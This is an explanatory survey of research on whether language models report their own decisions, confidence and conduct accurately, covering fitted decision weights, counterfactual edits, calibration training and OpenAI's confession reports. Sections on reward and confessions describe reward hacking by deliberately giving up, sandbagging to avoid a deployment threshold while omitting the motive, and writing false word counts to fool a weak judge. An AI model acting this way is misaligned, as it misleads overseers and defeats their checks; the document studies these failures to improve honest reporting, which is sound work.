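Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested four newer models without fine-tuning: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. They tested each model with and without reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software products and named the attribute that mattered most, in a fixed format such as "A. Safety." Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all of them.

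Weights fitted to each model's choices were used to predict its choices on new problems, and the predictions were right 80.4% of the time. The attribute that most strongly supported the predicted choice counted as the driver. The models named the driver in only 61.0% of cases. This rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano without reasoning on software to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policy.

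The 25% match rate from picking one of four attributes at random is too low a baseline, because the driver has to favour the predicted option. If only two attributes favour it, a model with no self-knowledge could name one of those two and be right half the time.

Freedman and Toni also tried a longer form in which the model, in a new conversation, scored how decisive each attribute was on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores were more repeatable than the single named attribute but no more accurate, with a match of 61.3%.

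Near-ties between attributes explain part of the mismatch. In the quarter of cases where the two strongest attributes were closest in influence, the named attribute differed from the one that most influenced the choice 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% where they were farthest apart. A form that allows only one reason forces an arbitrary choice when two attributes matter about equally.

The rest of the mismatch seems to be real. In 314 cases where the model named something other than the driver, removing information about the driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. The fitted weights were therefore the better guide to what drove the choice in these cases, though the named attribute often mattered too.

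### The change that would alter the answer

Suppose a model chooses flat A over flat B but would switch once A's rent rose by £150. A report that it would switch after a £1,000 rise is true but unhelpful, and a report that it would switch after a £50 rise is false. A good report must be valid, meaning that the change reverses the choice, and minimal, meaning that no smaller change would.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested both. Seven models predicted whether a person had a high income, a house was expensive or a patient had heart disease, using two to four features such as age and blood pressure. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. The models reported the changes they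 proposed in JSON, and the researchers tested each change in a new conversation.

When asked simply for a change that would reverse its prediction, OpenAI's o3 always gave a valid one. But it overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 42% of the maximum distance for houses and 50% for heart disease. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the maximum for every feature 46% of the time: five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

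When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change instead, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of valid reports fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time, up from 2.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid changes failed under every wording, so unstable predictions don't explain the failures.

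Newer work is more encouraging about validity. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were much more likely to suggest edits that reversed their own predictions, with a correlation of .87 between size and success. The edits also stayed close in meaning to the original text, but they may not have been the smallest edits that would reverse the prediction.

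### Whether part of the input mattered

In a yes-or-no question, the person asking supplies the change, so there is no need to search for the smallest one. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built such questions from mistakes and other unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program and said that its randomNum function, whose parameters were named "max" and "min", would return values from 2 to 9. The correct range was 2 to 11. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to one. The model is asked whether this renaming would change its description of the range, and the correct answer is yes.

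Because a model's responses vary, a single rerun isn't enough to answer such a question. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses for each version of a prompt and asked whether an edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted "yes" as correct if the measured change was at least 50 points and "no" if it was at most 15. The gap between these limits makes it less likely that chance determines which answer counts as correct.

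### Reports about internal computation

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested whether models can learn to report on what happens inside the network, and whether a model explains itself better than a different model does. The researchers obtained the correct answers by experiment, then fine-tuned models, called explainers, to predict them. They asked three kinds of question:

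- What does an internal feature respond to? The explainer receives the feature as a list of numbers in place of a word, and has to describe the text that activates it, such as "city names".
- What happens if some activations change? The model under study reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer will change and what it will be.
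- What happens without part of the input? The part is a hint such as "Hint: A" after a multiple-choice question, and the explainer makes the same two predictions.

The researchers scored feature descriptions in two ways. A language model judged how similar each description was to an existing label. A second language model used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each token of a text, and the score was the correlation with the real responses. These correlations for features of Llama-3.1-8B, and for its complete activations on ordinary text, were:

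| Explainer | New features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model itself) | .451 | .497 |
| Llama-3-8B | .446 | .493 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | .452 | .338 |
| Qwen3-8B | .406 | .211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | .364 | .433 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained its own complete activations much better than a model almost nine times its size did. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, did about as well, so similarity to the model under study may matter more than being the same model. Part of the difficulty for other models was reading the activations. The larger Llama needed a layer to convert them into its own format, and without separate training for that layer, its scores fell to .395 and .126.

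For the other two kinds of question, an explainer had to predict both whether the answer would change and what it would be. The share of exact matches was:

| Model explained | Explainer | Changed activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 33.1% |

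Each model explained its own changed activations better than the other model did. In the hint test, which used the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama did. The paper still reports a weaker form of self-knowledge, because each model predicted its own answers better than it predicted the other's. This isn't just because one model was easier to predict, since both would then have done better on that model.

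The hint results also show that a yes-or-no field can be uninformative without training. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 0.4% of cases, although the researchers chose the questions so that the answer changed in about half. Untrained Llama mostly repeated the hint as its predicted answer.

### Observation or a learned description

A model could report its weights accurately without observing how it makes decisions. The fine-tuning that taught GPT-4o to choose low ceilings for Macbeth could also have taught it to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and don't claim that the models introspected. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but agree that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring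 a decision as it happens.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable, citing work by Wang and colleagues, who made a model risk-seeking by training only a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to its activations. The model could still describe its new tendency, which the paper takes as a sign that such reports depend at least partly on an introspective mechanism.

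One way to separate the explanations is to change the model's behaviour and check whether its reports change to match. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to report whether its response would change without a given cue. The training answers described the model's behaviour before training, so some became outdated when training changed that behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour implied different reports, the model's report matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgments of personal conflicts and 63% for refusals. A model that had only learned to imitate the training answers should mostly have reported its old behaviour.

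This happened only when the training also penalised large changes in behaviour. Guo and colleagues then replaced activations at many points in the network. The replacements that most affected the model's answer also tended to affect its report most, with a correlation of .89, so the answer and the report appear to share some computation. This is good evidence that a trained model's reports can follow its current behaviour, at least for narrow questions about a named cue. However, GPT-4o's reports about Macbeth could still be stored descriptions.

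### When the yardstick is too simple

Fitted weights are also a simplified description of the model. Suppose a model rejects every flat more than five kilometres from work and then takes the cheapest one left. A logistic regression would give some weight to both price and distance, although distance makes no difference below five kilometres. If the model reported its rule accurately, it would score poorly because its report wouldn't match the fitted weights.

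Plunkett and colleagues largely avoided this problem with the random preferences, because they generated the training choices from weighted sums, but they had no such guarantee for the models' own preferences. Freedman and Toni call their fitted weights a reconstruction, not the truth. They got similar results with two other kinds of fitted model, and the experiments that removed attributes also support the reconstruction. But the reconstruction mispredicted about a fifth of the choices, so some reports that counted as wrong may have been right.

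### Reasons on demand

A required reason field produces an entry even when none of the reasons apply. Freedman and Toni tested for arbitrary entries by replacing a drug's durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label. The models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't picking at random. However, three relevant attributes were always available, which made it easy to give a plausible answer. The form also had no entry for preferring whichever option came first.

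Some choices may have no reason that anyone could put into words. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose protagonist changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit to the prompt. They filtered out such cases because they didn't expect anyone could predict them. For such a choice, the accurate entry in a self-report would be "cannot tell".

### What checkable reasons gain and lose

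Like other structured fields, these reports are easy to compare, and a program can also measure how wrong they are. A stated weight of 70 for price is more accurate if the fitted weight is 60 than if it is 10, but a prose explanation that mentions price may look equally good in both cases.

The formats can still miss a cause that nobody listed, such as the parameter names in the randomNum example. Anyone who already suspects a particular cause can often run the experiment instead of asking the model, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Asking the model saves work mainly when there are too many cases to test, and only if tests on a sample have shown that its answers are reliable.

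Yes-or-no answers can also mislead when several factors favour the same option. Suppose flat A is both cheaper and closer than B. The model would still choose A without the rents, because A is closer, or without the distances, because A is cheaper. The correct answer to "Did the rent change your choice?" is therefore no, and the same goes for distance, although together they decided the choice. Weights can represent both factors, but they can't express a rule such as the five-kilometre limit. For that, the record needs a field for conditions or a note in prose.

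## Training models to report accurately

Training made GPT-4o's reports of its decision weights considerably more accurate, and researchers have also used training to improve other fields in self-reports. The result depends on what the training rewards. If people rate records by how convincing they look, a confidence score of 95 beside a well-argued answer will tend to get a good rating whether or not the answer is right, so the model learns to write convincing records. To teach accuracy, trainers have to score each entry against something outside the record, such as an answer key.

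Ordinary training on questions with known answers doesn't teach a model to report its confidence accurately. It typically gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong guess is penalized no more than "I don't know".

### A penalty that favours the truth

The formula for the penalty also matters, because some formulas reward overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right, and the penalty is the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model states 0.7, the penalty is 0.3 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.42. If it states 1, the penalty is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.30. The model therefore does best by claiming to be certain.

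Squaring the distance removes this incentive. The average cost of stating .7 is .7 × .09 + .3 × .49, or .21. Stating .9 costs .25 and stating 1 costs .30. For a true chance $p$ and a stated confidence $c$, the average cost is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, and the term before it is zero only when $c$ equals $p$, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its confidence truthfully. A penalty with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Averaged over many answers, this penalty is the Brier score mentioned earlier.

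The squared penalty also rewards a model for distinguishing answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. Suppose half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 50% chance. Stating .7 for all of them is perfectly calibrated and gives an average penalty of .21, but stating .9 for the first half and .5 for the second reduces the average penalty to .17.

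### Training the confidence tokens

*ConfTuner* applies this rule to the tokens that the model could write in the confidence field. If $q_i$ is the probability of writing the number $i$ and $y$ is the outcome, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

For example, suppose an answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of .8 and "10" a probability of .2. The penalty is .65. Swapping the two probabilities would reduce it to .17, so training shifts probability from "90" to "10". The penalty is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance that the answer is right. The method only requires labels for whether each answer was right, so nobody has to decide how much confidence it deserved.

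The researchers trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. They tested them on new HotpotQA questions and four other datasets. These are the averages over all five:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .277 | .108 | .592 | .674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .378 | .287 | .616 | .686 |
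| Ministral-8B | .439 | .188 | .522 | .681 |

The gains were uneven. Qwen's ECE on school mathematics problems hardly changed, from .131 to .130, and it was still .421 on HotpotQA. Ministral's AUROC on one dataset stayed close to chance, at .515. But the training carried over to another format. When the models had to write "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a number, their average AUROC was .077 to .145 higher than before training.

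The method also worked on another model's answers. The researchers trained a version of Llama to rate answers by GPT-4o, and Llama's ratings had a lower ECE than GPT-4o's own (.097 against .164) and a higher AUROC (.628 against .595). Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal computation, so an accurate confidence rating doesn't have to come from self-knowledge. However, GPT-4o hadn't received the same training, so the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4o could learn to rate itself.

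### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

*ConfTuner* trains the confidence field. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to improve its answers at the same time, through reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCR, subtracts the squared penalty from the usual reward for a right answer:

$$\text{reward}=y-(c-y)^2.$$

A right answer with a confidence of .7 earns .91, and a wrong one earns −.49. If the model's stated confidence equals the true chance $p$ that its answer is right, its average reward is $p-p(1-p)$, or $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model should choose the answer most likely to be right and report that answer's true chance of being right. If Jupiter has a 70% chance of being right and Saturn 20%, answering Jupiter with a confidence of .7 earns .49 on average, and answering Saturn with a confidence of .2 earns .04.

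Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, from some of which they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence, each in a marked section. They compared it with the untrained model and with one that they had rewarded only for right answers:

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
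|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | .53 | 53.3% | .40 |
| Rewarded for right answers | 63.0% | .37 | 53.9% | .46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | .03 | 56.2% | .21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On other questions, it halved the untrained model's expected calibration error (ECE) to .21, which is still high. Rewarding only right answers made the error on those questions worse. After RLCR, the model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question, so that the total exceeded 1.

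Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward, not the written analysis. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of .09 without the analysis. The model rewarded only for right answers had an ECE of .37, which fell just to .34 when it was asked to write the same analysis.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the first model's answers were right. On HotpotQA, the second model did nearly as well as RLCR, with an ECE of .07. In mathematics the two had the same ECE, but the second model was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of .78 against .67. RLCR did better on unfamiliar questions and needs only one model.

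For mathematics, Damani and colleagues also trained the model on 500 worked examples before reinforcement learning, with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC to .78, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR and 47.8% for the untrained model. They suspect that the examples made the model forget some of what it knew.

### Giving up on purpose

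If a proper scoring rule is the only reward, it can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Under the squared penalty, a model that has a 70% chance of being right and honestly states 70% confidence receives an average penalty of .21. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0, it receives no penalty.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. They also identify a subtler version. If the reward for a right answer stays at 1 but the penalty doubles, an honest model's average reward is $2p^2-p$, where $p$ is its chance of being right. This is negative when $p$ is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions.

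They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources. Its accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus squared penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Models that gave up wrote answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The size of the effect is hard to predict, though. The double penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to nearly zero on another.

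In some uses, an overconfident mistake can do more harm than an unnecessary check. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, without letting models earn more reward by giving up. The models' confidence generally shifted in the intended direction.

### Numbers the model never tries

Another limitation of reinforcement learning is that a model learns only from what it writes. If it never states a confidence of 30%, it can't learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three recent open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of the answers were wrong. The paper also proves that the training signal for each number is proportional to how often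 the model writes it.

After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still mostly used a few high numbers for its confidence scores. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower, so a user could hardly have told from the confidence field that the problems were harder.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the share of responses that are right and its own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 60% are right, the target is .80 for a right response and .30 for a wrong one, so the average target is still .60. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learns the confidence targets from all these responses but learns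 reasoning only from the right ones.

Adding CalibSFT before RLCR reduced the average ECE from .145 to .086 in mathematics and from .312 to .182 on other questions, and accuracy rose slightly. It also improved ECE and AUROC with four other reinforcement learning methods. Unlike the worked examples that Damani and colleagues tried, it didn't reduce accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

Training may mostly improve how a model expresses a signal it already has. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after calibration training, a model reported low confidence in most of its wrong answers. The changes inside the network were consistent with the last stages of the computation translating an existing signal more clearly into the written number. All this work concerns single answers, and according to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier methods didn't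 train a model to predict whether it would eventually succeed at a long task.

### A structured report of conduct

Confidence has a simple yardstick because an answer is either right or wrong. A report on whether a model followed its instructions is harder to score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train such reports, which the company calls confessions. After the model has answered a user, a system message asks it for a report with three parts:

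1. every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied, whether stated or implied;
2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one;
3. any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had described the sport as requested but had not met the word counts, and that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

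OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these reports. A separate reward model scored each report on the completeness of its list of objectives, the accuracy of its analysis and its coverage of uncertainties. This score did not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated could keep that reward and receive a second one for reporting the cheating.

Even when the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, training one can still affect the other, because the same network writes both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The adapter is switched off while the main model answers, so training it can't change those answers.

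### What the 4.4% figure means

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct, such as hallucination and cheating. It reports that the probability of a false negative, meaning the model "not complying with instructions and then not confessing to it", averaged 4.4%. Read literally, the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model complied.

Other figures support that reading. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article summarising the research, reports that the model confessed to its misbehaviour at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations. In the twelfth, it must have missed more than half of its violations. That alone would bring the average miss rate among violations to at least about 4.2%, so the average could be 4.4% only if the model missed almost no violations in the other 11.

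The article also gives results for five tests of hallucination, as shares of all cases:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to only 95.3%. Excluding the unexplained remainder, the model failed to confess about 7% of its hallucinations. If the remainder were all missed hallucinations, the rate would be 16%. The model also falsely confessed in about 21% of cases when it hadn't hallucinated, and roughly one in five of its confessions was false. Using the reports to select answers for review would catch most hallucinations but also lead reviewers to check many sound answers.

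The 4.4% figure is a share of all cases, so it also depends on how often the model misbehaves. If the model broke instructions in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations. If it broke them in 10% of cases, it would have failed to confess 44%.

### How much the training changed

A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026), compared reports from before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before training, it usually claimed good behaviour or didn't mention the misconduct in question. When the model had behaved badly, the trained version was more likely to list the misconduct as a failure to meet an objective, instead of saying it wasn't sure whether it had occurred.

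Results appeared to get worse on one test, for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, it accurately reported that it had submitted wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to avoid exceeding the threshold. A form meant to explain behaviour would need to cover both conduct and motive.

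### Is honesty the easiest way to earn the reward?

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that can fool the judge of its answers will usually have no reason to fool the judge of its confessions, even if it could. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating. Cheating is then the best way to earn the reward for the answer. If falsely denying it would also fool the judge of the confession half the time, the model would earn more on average by showing how it cheated, provided the judge accepts this more than half the time.

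OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak judge, a model that was bad at counting, for both answers and confessions in tasks with word limits. The trained model learned to exploit the judge, for example by writing false word counts after its sentences, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. The confessions still improved, until the model reported nearly all its failures. Barak and colleagues add that the confessions were also highly accurate when the model had complied, so it was not simply confessing every time.

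This supports the argument in a favourable setting, since a miscounted sentence is easy to check once someone has pointed it out. Critics have objected that subtler misconduct may be hard both to detect and to explain. If the judge caught a false denial 1% of the time, but misunderstood a true admission and marked it down 5% of the time, a denial would earn the reward 99% of the time and an admission only 95%. A model could also confess to something trivial and leave out something serious, because the judge can't penalise an omission it doesn't detect.

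Developers could give the judge more computing time, or offer a larger reward for admitting to more serious misconduct. But the larger reward might encourage exaggeration, and both remedies still depend on a judge that can recognise a true admission.

### Judging without an answer key

The judge doesn't need to know whether the model complied, so developers can add confessions to any training task, including those where nobody has checked the answers. OpenAI expects models to learn honesty because a true account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a coherent false one.

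A judge without an answer key can only assess whether the model's account is consistent with the evidence the judge sees. If the model misreads an instruction and writes a clear report based on that misreading, a judge that makes the same mistake will reward it. Training would then reinforce a plausible but inaccurate report. The squared penalty for confidence avoids this problem where the outcomes are known, because the score depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right, so a persuasive argument can't improve it.

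A small independent replication separated the two issues by checking confessions against actual word counts. It trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps, with a weaker model judging the answers. The confessions became more honest, though most answers still included false word counts. The confessions also remained honest when prompts pressured the model to appear compliant, but they were rarely honest when the prompt ordered it to always claim full compliance.

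The replication provides only limited support for the original result. The prompt asked the model to write a word count after each sentence, so the model didn't come up with this technique on its own. Because a program supplied the true counts, the experiment couldn't show whether a judge without them would also produce honest reports.

### Errors the model has not noticed

A model can't confess to an error it hasn't noticed. OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. In the replication, most of the incorrect confessions disappeared when the prompt told models to number every word before reporting, which also suggests that the models had failed to check their work rather than hidden what they knew.

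That explanation is harder to confirm for other kinds of misconduct. Anyone can check a word count, but an investigator who sees only a false report about a judgement call can't easily tell whether the model was confused or was concealing misconduct.

A trained confidence field can help with errors the model doesn't notice. If a model is often wrong about obscure dates, the squared penalty trains it to state low confidence in them, even when it can't find a mistake in a particular answer. A confidence rating can only indicate that an answer may be wrong, without identifying the error as a confession does. The uncertainties field in a confession might also indicate possible errors, but a judge without an answer key can't calibrate it.

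Like other forms, a confession can miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge. They tested whether a monitor (a model that looks for signs of particular behaviour) did better with the confession, the reasoning or both. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with reasoning, but in some cases confessions improved the results.

Many of those tests looked for the influence of a hint or a bias. The model may not regard such influence as a violation, and so has no reason to confess it. Confessions have an advantage when the model answers without written reasoning, since OpenAI found that they also worked in that case. Barak and colleagues suggest that the model may benefit from access to its own internal computation while it confesses. They had not yet tested this by comparing the model's reports on its own answers with its reports on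 another model's answers.

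## Testing whether a report is evidence about the model

A confession, a confidence score or a reason code is evidence only if it should change what a reader believes. How much it should change that belief depends on how often the model gives the report when it is true, compared with how often it gives the same report when it is false. The higher the first rate is relative to the second, the stronger the evidence.

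Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to programming tasks have a hidden problem, such as a test that the model skipped, and that each record has a field for flagging it. The model flags 80% of the answers that have the problem and 10% of those that don't. For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No problem | 90 | 810 | 900 |

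Of the 170 flagged answers, 80 have the problem, so a flag raises the probability from 10% to 47%. The absence of a flag lowers it to 20 in 830, or 2.4%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{problem}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{no problem}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{problem})}{P(\text{no problem})}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{problem})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{no problem})}=\frac{1}{9}\times 8=\frac{8}{9}.$$

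The factor of 8 is the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how strongly a flag indicates the problem, separately from how common the problem is. If 1% of answers had the problem, the same flag would raise the probability to only 7.5%. A model that flagged every answer would catch every problem, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so a flag would not change the probability that an answer has the problem.

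Accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure. The model in the example correctly judges 890 of the 1,000 answers, while a model that never flagged anything would correctly judge 900.

A high likelihood ratio doesn't show where the information comes from. Another model might flag the same problems after reading the same answers. The flags would still be useful, but they would not show that the model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Researchers have several tests for this, some of which rule out more alternative explanations than others.

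### Predicting the model's own behaviour

The simplest test is to compare a report with what the model later does. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model had to imagine continuing the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and give the second character of its response. The answer "o" was right if the model continued the list with "Togo" in a separate conversation. The researchers asked about a property of the response because a model could predict the response itself just by continuing the list. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

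Binder and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour. It was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always given the most common answer to each type of question. After they trained it on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new sets of questions rose to 49.4%.

A model's correct prediction of its own behaviour is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because some behaviour is easy to predict. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, anyone who always predicts "even" will be right 80% of the time. Other predictions only require knowledge of the subject. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a forum post, gives the example of asking a model whether it would say that Lincoln was the 14th president. The model can answer using facts about Lincoln, without examining its own beliefs.

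### Comparing the model with an outside observer

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of a person who knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while other people have to infer it. The paper also shows how easily a model's report can appear to reflect such access. A model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. But a different model could infer the temperature at least as accurately from the same prompt and sentence. The first model's reports followed the style of the text instead of the actual setting.

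Binder and colleagues applied this test to predictions of behaviour. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained another on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model's responses to new sets of questions:

| Target model | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
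| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. In a separate test, more data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples.

The trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. If a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% probability that the second letter of its answer will be "a". On one such task, the average error in Llama's probabilities fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, compared with 21.3 after cross-training. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they didn't supply these probabilities. Llama improved less on other properties.

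In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions asking GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The advantage disappeared on some questions that matter more in practice. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5%. The models also couldn't predict properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulating its response internally, which may only be possible when the response is short.

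### Why another observer test found no advantage

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences where only one was grammatical. They measured each model's preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ directly, from the probabilities it gave them:

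$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2).$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better and calculated its stated preference from the probabilities of its possible replies. A model with privileged access should have stated preferences that match its own direct preferences better than those of a nearly identical model. Some of the models they compared differed only in their random starting weights.

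A model's stated preferences matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more similar. But once Song and colleagues accounted for similarity, a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. Even within one model, the correlation never exceeded .25. The models usually identified the grammatical sentence, whether measured by their answers or their probabilities, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the question. The result was the same when the models had to choose the next word in real or nonsensical text.

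The studies differ in three ways that could explain the conflict:

- Binder and colleagues trained models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues only prompted them. The ability may need training.
- Binder and colleagues used observers from other model families. GPT-4o may predict Llama poorly because the models process text differently, and a closer relative of Llama might have done as well as Llama itself.
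- The tasks required different information. A model might be able to simulate a short response without being able to report how probable it finds two sentences.

Later evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect themselves and each other, and found no advantage for self-prediction, so training doesn't always produce one. In the tests of internal features described earlier, Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B's activations about as well as that model did, which supports the explanation based on similarity. But *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained a separate reporting channel that did better than outside models with the same training data. It concludes that privileged access probably contributed, but that the experiment doesn't show whether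 the channel can report internal states that never affect the model's output.

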